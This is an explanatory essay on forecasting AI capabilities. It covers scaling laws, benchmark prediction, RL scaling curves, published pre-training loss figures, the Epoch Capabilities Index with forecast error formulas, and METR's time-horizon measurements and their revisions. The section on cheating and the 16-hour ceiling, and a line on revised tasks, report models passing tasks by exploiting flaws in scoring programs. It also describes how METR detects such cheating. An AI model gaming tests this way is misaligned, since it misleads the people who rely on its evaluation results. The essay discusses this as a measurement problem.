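A model's probability for the right option can double at each step, as a scaling law might predict, while its answer goes from right to wrong and back. This can happen because models that learn more about a subject also assign more probability to plausible wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks. They converted the loss on the right answer to its probability, then to its share of the probability among the listed options, and finally to a score of right or wrong. Each conversion weakened the relationship with compute. They concluded that forecasters also need to predict how probability moves among the wrong options.

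Meta avoided some of this difficulty with a two-stage forecast, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It first used small models, trained with up to 10²² operations, to predict the largest Llama 3 model's loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, using the small models and its older Llama 2 models. The accuracy forecast was only slightly too low, although the largest Llama 3 model used nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. As with GPT-4, the developer was predicting its own model's score on a test that existing models could already partly do.

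### Predicting scores without the developer's data

Outsiders usually have only published scores and rough estimates of training compute. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) tested forecasts based on such data by extrapolating the results of eleven model families to models with ten times as much compute. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average, and his predictions for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18 points. Averaging helps because a task where models do unexpectedly well partly cancels out one where they do unexpectedly badly. But he tested only a tenfold increase in compute, and compute is growing more than a hundredfold every three years.

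Another approach predicts scores on some tests from scores on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) collected results for about 100 public models and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation among their benchmark scores. The largest factor behaves like a measure of general ability, much like the Epoch Capabilities Index. Within a family of models, it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves relating these factors to scores on harder tests. Using curves fitted only to weaker models, they closely predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools. They had only a couple of strong models to check this against.

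This method predicts a model's score on one test from its results on others, but a model of 2029 has no results yet. Forecasters therefore have to extend the general ability score first. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., February 2025) extended the trend in general ability by release date and converted it into scores on agent benchmarks. It predicted that the best systems would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. This was about 6 points too high, a respectable result for a forecast made almost a year ahead.

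The published successes may make benchmark scores look more predictable than they are. Lourie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined earlier results on 46 tasks and found a simple, predictable relationship between loss and score in only 39% of cases. On the other tasks, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear pattern. Small changes in the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely and even reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Many of the models were small and did little better than guessing on the harder tasks, so the failure rate may be different for frontier models. Still, these results are a good reason to distrust any single-benchmark forecast based on a neat curve from a few small models.

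### Scaling reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pre-training. When reasoning models arrived, developers began to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, for which they had no comparable formula.

Khatri and colleagues (2025) offered one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). They fitted

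R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

where R is the success rate on problems held back from training, R₀ the rate before reinforcement learning and C the compute spent on it. R_max is the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s the steepness of the curve. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for R_max, 10,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1 for s, success would be 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and almost 60% after a million. The last tenfold increase buys less than 4 points.

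The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. They also found that some methods learn quickly but level off at a lower performance, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs can choose the wrong one.

This gives forecasters much less evidence than the pre-training law does. The prediction covered a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000. The curve describes performance on problems similar to those in training, but forecasters need to know how much the training will help with other work. The ceiling may also change when a developer starts from a better base model or creates new practice problems.

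In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord was pessimistic about the returns from reinforcement learning. Using charts OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, he estimated that about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute improves a model as much as letting it use 100 times as much compute to answer. That would make reinforcement learning an expensive way to progress once it is no longer a small part of the training budget. His estimate relies heavily on one model and a mathematics contest, and training methods have changed since.

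### OpenAI's perplexity figures

For years, outsiders had to guess whether pre-training was still improving at the closed companies. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity, or loss, of its base models, which have been through pre-training but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures this loss on the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased model at 0.732, 机器之心 reports. The typical probability that a model gives to the next token of OpenAI's code has risen from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

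Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures from his post that 机器之心 reproduces show how much this omission matters. The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

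| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. A forecaster who had known OpenAI's losses in advance and used them to predict scores would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

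Anthropic's models show the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but those for Anthropic's own models are. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best internal model of November 2026, loss fell by 0.012, six times as much, but the score rose by only 6.9 points. No fixed ratio of score gain to loss reduction fits both steps.

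In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve, which bends in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's account of the analysis, the Epoch Capabilities Index has not sped up nearly as much.

People disagree about the cause of the bend. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in small part to AI systems helping with the work. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fast stretch is catching up, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. This is a guess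 from public remarks and press reports, but it fits the flat years before 2026 well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

The bend may also be partly due to how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token instead of 0.90. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its early progress could look slower than it was. This couldn't explain a bend in 2026, though, unless the tokenizer or the test data changed again. thezvi doubts that the shape is an artefact but notes that the amount of held-out code is small. Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 base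 model on the same code with the same tokenizer and reports a loss of 0.819, so some comparisons between companies are possible.

The choice of line shifts the forecast by roughly one to two years. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, loss would reach that range in February to March 2027 at the fast rate, or between spring 2028 and spring 2029 at the slow rate.

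A forecaster also can't extend the fast rate for three years, because that would bring the loss down to about 0.26 in late 2029, which may be below the lowest loss any model can reach. This minimum is E in the scaling law, and OpenAI doesn't know its value for its own code. As models approach it, loss will fall more slowly, but OpenAI expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability. A forecaster could then easily mistake a flattening loss curve for a slowdown in AI progress.

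Loss could also become less informative if companies agree to limit it, as Pachocki proposes. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that developers could make their loss figures look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't choose models by their loss.

A correct forecast of loss is not enough to predict what a model can do. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that this ability would appear at that level. He expects further capabilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be."

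## Extending a trend line and how its error grows

Forecasters who can't calculate future abilities from inputs can still extend the trend in past results. Researchers have tested this method most thoroughly on older technologies, where they can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened.

### Evidence from older technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on yearly costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to a technology's data up to some past year and comparing the forecast with the later costs.

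Two simple rules did well. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles. Wright's law did only slightly better, because production usually grew exponentially and so doubled at regular intervals.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules' errors and found that in the vast majority of cases both missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Averaging their forecasts therefore does little to reduce the error. The same is probably true of forecasts that extend AI scores by date and by training compute, as long as compute keeps growing at a steady rate.

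A rule that combined time with production matched past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They blamed overfitting, in which a flexible rule fits random variation in the data along with the trend.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) measured the errors of forecasts made with Moore's law alone. It used 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, such as milk (2% a year) and DNA sequencing (57% a year). Each forecast used only the previous five yearly changes. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, the errors grew with lead time much as a simple formula predicts. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Some trends changed, but not often or sharply enough to make the method fail.

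This record looks somewhat better than it should because Farmer and Lafond had dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They chose which ones to drop using each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had.

### A random walk with drift

Their model of progress is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

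Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n is that year's random shock. The effects of shocks last, so an unusually large fall in cost one year lowers the starting point for every later year. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest value, even if it lies off the long-run line, and add the estimated drift for each year ahead.

Two things then make the forecast wrong. If K² is the variance of one year's shock, t independent shocks add up to a variance of t × K². The forecaster also has the drift slightly wrong, because she estimated it from only m past changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the same mistake enters every year, so after t years it contributes t² × K²/m. Together,

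expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m).

This table gives the part in brackets:

| Lead time | m = 3 | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| 2 years | 3.33 | 2.25 |
| 3 years | 6.00 | 3.56 |
| 10 years | 43.33 | 16.25 |

With three past changes, the squared error at three years is 6 / 1.33 = 4.5 times the squared error at one year, so the typical error is about 2.1 times as large. Half of the squared error at three years comes from error in estimating the drift. A longer history reduces this part, but even if the drift were known exactly, the squared error would be three times as large at three years as at one.

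The ratio of 4.5 describes how fast the error grows, but a forecaster also needs K to know how large the error is, and three changes are too few to estimate K reliably. When Farmer and Lafond measure errors against an estimated K, they multiply the formula by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor doubles the expected squared error when m = 5, and the expected squared error has no finite value when m = 3.

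Squared errors in the real data were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond matched them by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. With that correction and m = 3, the squared error at three years is about 7 times the one-year figure.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

To apply any of this to AI, a forecaster needs a long series of comparable measurements, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

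score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α is high if the benchmark's problems are all about equally hard. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Suppose a benchmark has α = 2 and the best model's capability rises by 0.55 a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found. If the best score starts at 25%, it rises to 50% after one year, then to 75%, 90% and 96% over the next three. Capability rises by the same amount each year, but the score gains only 6 points in the last year.

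Overlapping benchmarks make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test puts the easy and hard tests on the same scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduced those scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes the index on another scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 150.

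The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the roughly straight rise over time is a finding rather than a result of how the scores were fitted. However, nobody has shown that each point on the scale represents an equal amount of ability.

A single overall score also hides differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has the highest overall score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, though, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

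Epoch AI has since changed the fitting method to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Tim H (2026) points to a weakness of the new version in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. An S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and analysts have to replace (or clip) it with a slightly lower score. Clipping to 99% makes α(C − D) equal 4.6, while clipping to 99.9% makes it 6.9. This choice matters more as the best models get perfect scores on more tests.

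### The ECI trend and a forecast for 2028

From 2023 to late 2025, the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One unit equals about 24 ECI points, so the rise was about 13 ECI points a year.

A line with one bend fits better. When Ho and colleagues estimated the date of the bend from the data, the best fit put it in April 2024, with gains of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. On the published index, the gain rose from 8.1 to 15.3 points a year, according to Aigazine, a news site that reported Epoch AI's data. The bend might be due to chance, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time, and later data fit a faster pace. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 show a gain of 14 points a year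 since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Ho and colleagues extended the line with slope 0.55 by three years, which gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. That is about 192 ECI points, or three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the slope fell to 0.42 and the forecast to 3.8.

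In the one retrospective test of the method, a line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. That cutoff was chosen as a hard case because reasoning models were about to arrive.

The size of the error depends heavily on where the line starts. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, a line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 rises by 3 points a year. Extended to August 2025, it reaches 133, but GPT-5, released that month, scored 150. Part of the problem is that GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If the true score was 121, the line would be more than twice as steep but still about 12 points too low at GPT-5's release.

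The 2028 forecast has done well so far. The 0.55 line passes through about 164 points in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 166, less than two months ahead of the line and well within the score's uncertainty. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra may be much further ahead. In Kaplan's figures, it scores 176.4 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, about nine points above the line. The two versions of the index give o1 nearly the same score but differ by two points on o3, and they may differ more at the top of the scale.

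### The error formula applied to the ECI

This calculation uses half-year steps because the current trend is so short that yearly steps would give only two changes. In mid-September 2024, the best ECI score was 136.6. It rose by 6.0, 7.3, 8.6 and 7.5 points over the next four half-years, reaching 166 with Astra. The changes average 7.3 points, and their standard deviation, which estimates K, is about 1 point.

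Three years is six steps, so the central forecast for September 2029 is 210. The expected squared error is K² × (6 + 6²/4), or 15K², so the typical error is about 4 points. The 90% range is about 201 to 219, which allows for K being estimated from only four changes.

That range is much too narrow because the four changes come from a smooth stretch with no bend like the one in April 2024. If the pace halved tomorrow, the index would reach about 188 in September 2029, and if it doubled, about 254. Both are far outside the range. Farmer and Lafond's error estimates include such breaks because they pooled the histories of 53 technologies, some of which contained changes in trend, but general AI capability has only one history.

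More models don't make that history longer. In a random walk, the estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the values in between don't affect it. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that raised the record between September 2024 and June 2026, a span of 21 months. For estimating the drift, all 13 give hardly more information than the first and last alone.

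The record score also can't fall. A disappointing AI model leaves it unchanged, while a very good one can raise it by several points in a day, so the shocks aren't symmetric, although the forecasting model assumes they are. The shocks may be large too. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, and AI is improving very fast.

The starting point is also uncertain, because analysts have to estimate a model's capability, whereas they can look up the price of a solar panel. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress. Epoch AI has also published scores of both 161 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, because refitting the index changes the scores of older models. A forecast that starts from the latest score includes all of that score's error.

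### A line, an exponential or an S-curve

So far the shape of the curve has been fixed in advance, and only its slope was uncertain. But forecasters also have to choose the shape, and past data often can't tell them which one to use. The usual S-curve is

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r the speed and t₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint it is almost exactly an exponential, around the midpoint it is almost a straight line, and only later does it visibly flatten. In this invented example, all three curves pass through roughly the same values over the past year:

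| | Exponential | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Six months ago | 58 | 58 | 67 |
| Today | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In one year | 300 | 247 | 167 |
| In two years | 900 | 425 | 233 |
| In three years | 2,700 | 537 | 300 |

With noisy measurements, a forecaster today couldn't distinguish the exponential from the S-curve. The two differ by less than a fifth after one year, but by a factor of five after three. The S-curve has a ceiling of 600, which the forecaster couldn't infer from the data up to today.

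Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make this argument with METR's time horizons. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 models that had set records between 2019 and November 2025. Its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. METR had also tried an S-curve but put the midpoint far in the future.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because they fitted it to minimise the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fitted the exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Suppose a curve predicts 2 minutes for a model whose time horizon is 1 minute, and 110 minutes for one whose time horizon is 100. When the errors are squared in minutes, the second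 miss counts 100 times as much as the first, but in logarithms the first counts about 50 times as much as the second. A fit in minutes therefore follows the newest models closely and nearly ignores the early ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They want to show that a plateau is plausible, and don't claim a rigorous forecast.

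They also propose a model in which a time horizon depends on a base model's ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They show mathematically that a product of S-curves with staggered midpoints keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last midpoint has passed. On this view, the exponential trend comes from separate breakthroughs and lasts as long as new ones keep arriving. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their model gives values similar to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

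Newer ECI scores are already evidence against the simple S-curve. The curve's midpoint falls two months before GPT-5's release, and its ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, so under this curve no later model could have double GPT-5's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that an extra 0.55 units of capability go with a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. At that rate, the 16 ECI points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra imply a time horizon about twelve times as long. The conversion is rough because they fitted it to weaker models, but it would have to be badly wrong for the curve to be right.

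The model with two S-curves is harder to reject. It allows the time horizon to roughly double after June 2026. On the same conversion, the ECI trend implies a doubling about every four months, so the best models of early 2027 should provide a fair test. GPT-6.2 Astra would already contradict the model if Anthropic's score for it carries over to Epoch AI's scale. Even then, Ge and colleagues could add a third S-curve for whatever drove the latest gains, and the revised model would fit past data at least as well.

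## Task length as a measure of progress

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. This is much easier to picture than an ECI score, since GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 doesn't show what the model can do. In April, Lee (2026) called METR's plot of time horizons the most famous chart in AI and warned that it might soon be obsolete, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

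### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software work and machine-learning research. Sixty-six take a person 30 seconds or less and were included so that even weak early models could do some. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the other seven are eight-hour research problems. A program scores every task.

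METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of 558 timed attempts succeeded on the tasks that take a minute or more.

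Then the models try. METR connects each model to software that lets it use tools and work in many steps, and runs it six times on every task. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and H is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t equals H. β determines how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was about a fifth of the 50% time horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

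This table applies that curve to a model with a one-hour time horizon, using example tasks from the paper:

| Task | Time a person needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.8% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 97% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 84% |
| Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 51% |
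| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours | 14% |

Individual tasks follow the curve only loosely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Still, according to METR's blog summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

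A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are. People often take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work, so it doesn't give a model a longer time horizon.

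### Testing the forecast of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released since 2019 and found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. Based on this trend, they expected AI to reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024.

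There is now enough data to test the trend. METR later put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. If task length had kept doubling every 207 days, just under seven months, the best model would have reached a little over 3 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was measured at about 12 hours. The old trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so progress was about 13 months ahead of the forecast after a year.

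Both measurements are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally and gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But even 5.3 hours would be five months ahead of the trend. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes, and starting the trend at 106 minutes would give a forecast of 5.6 hours. The seven-month trend could therefore have held only if METR had underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet and overestimated Opus 4.6, both by nearly as much as the intervals allow.

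The miss also weakens an argument that many sceptics found persuasive in 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to reading the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The first claim still holds, since a time horizon on software tasks isn't a measure of AGI. But the case against aggressive forecasts relied on the seven-month doubling time, and progress has been much faster.

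### How new tasks changed the trend

In early January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gave the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 50 minutes. By the end of the month, the estimate had risen to 5 hours and 20 minutes, although the model hadn't changed.

METR (2026) released a new version of its task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. That left 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but this had a relatively small effect.

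These are some of the old and new time horizons in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
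| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Most of the new values lie within the old intervals, but the values for older models moved down and those for newer models moved up, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old values for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

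Small changes like these compound over three years. A doubling time of 109 days gives about 1,070-fold growth, and one of 89 days gives about 5,000-fold. METR's two sets of models differed slightly, but most of the gap comes from a different choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks are better and that they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A forecaster can't tell from this which doubling time is correct, because each describes progress on a particular collection of tasks.

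On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at recent rates. The table above predates the correction, and Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came two days after it.

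### Cheating and the 16-hour ceiling

A model can pass a task without doing the work, for instance by finding a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such attempts by hand, with keywords and with language models. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score.

Their decisions can greatly change the time horizons measured for the best models. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours when cheating counts as failure. On the curve above, it would succeed on 36% of 32-hour tasks. If it also passed by cheating in another 14% of attempts, counting those as successes would raise its score at that length to 50% and double its time horizon to about 32 hours. But it isn't clear that every cheat should count as a failure, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

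Long tasks are also scarce. Most of the tasks behind the original results took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even in the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Once a model can do most of the suite, its 50% point depends on how it does on a few tasks whose lengths are partly guesses. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress.

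In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, a length for which METR has many more tasks. Forecasters who want a question that can be resolved in a year or two should probably ask about the 80% time horizon, since the best models will take longer to reach the limit of reliable measurement at that success rate.

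### The update of 20 November 2026

METR responded to the ceiling with another set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes more open-ended work. Models still did worse than people on some tasks that call for judgement.

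The exponential trend continued in software. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The calculations below take "about a working week", a rounded figure, as 40 hours.

Forty hours is far above the 2025 forecast. A doubling time of 207 days, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, gives only 6.4 hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. The trend METR published in January was much closer. Its doubling time of 89 days, starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours and 20 minutes, gives 48 hours, or a few hours less if METR's March correction lowered the starting value.

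The result also agrees with the ECI, which implied a twelvefold rise over GPT-5, to 43 hours. The agreement may be partly luck, because the November tasks are different. But a week is far above the ceiling of the simple S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024 and about the same as the 109 days on its original tasks. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to show a slowdown, but it also gives no evidence that growth has sped up further. Faisal and Newsroom America both compare the new figure with an earlier doubling time of about four months, which is close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023. The original study found a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019.

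If METR's length estimates for long tasks are wrong, the doubling time will be wrong too. The length of tasks that models can do rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 hours for Astra in just over 18 months, doubling every 3.4 months. If the tasks Astra can do would take people 20 hours instead of 40, the doubling time would be 4.2 months. An error that changed all task lengths by the same factor would cancel out, but METR relies on estimates more often for long tasks, which largely determine the newest models' scores.

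The original forecast of a one-month time horizon between late 2028 and early 2031 now looks much too late. Going from 40 hours to 167 hours, which is one month of work, takes about two more doublings. That would happen around April 2027 at the current rate, or in November 2027 at seven months per doubling. Growth would have to slow to about one doubling a year for the forecast to come true.

### Objections to the method

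The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Each has clear instructions and a program that can check the result, while much real work has neither. METR largely accepts this. In its March 2025 summary, it had already written that models couldn't reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, despite rising time horizons. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that she had devised a 16-point "messiness" score to measure how unrealistic the tasks were, and that most weren't very messy.

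Kwa and colleagues used this messiness score to check whether the trend depends on tidy tasks. A task counts as messier if, for example, the situation changes while the model works on it. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the suite. If this still holds, models will reach a given task length later on messy tasks, but their progress won't be slower. The evidence is limited, though, because even the messier half was fairly tidy. In later work, METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

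Another objection is that the people METR times are skilled but new to the project. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. A model with a 40-hour time horizon might therefore only be able to do tasks that take a maintainer 2 to 8 hours.

A forecaster can correct for this fairly easily if the ratio stays fixed. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 5 means a delay of about 8 months, and a factor of 18 means 15 months. Kwa and colleagues similarly noted that even if their own measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that do days or weeks of software work.

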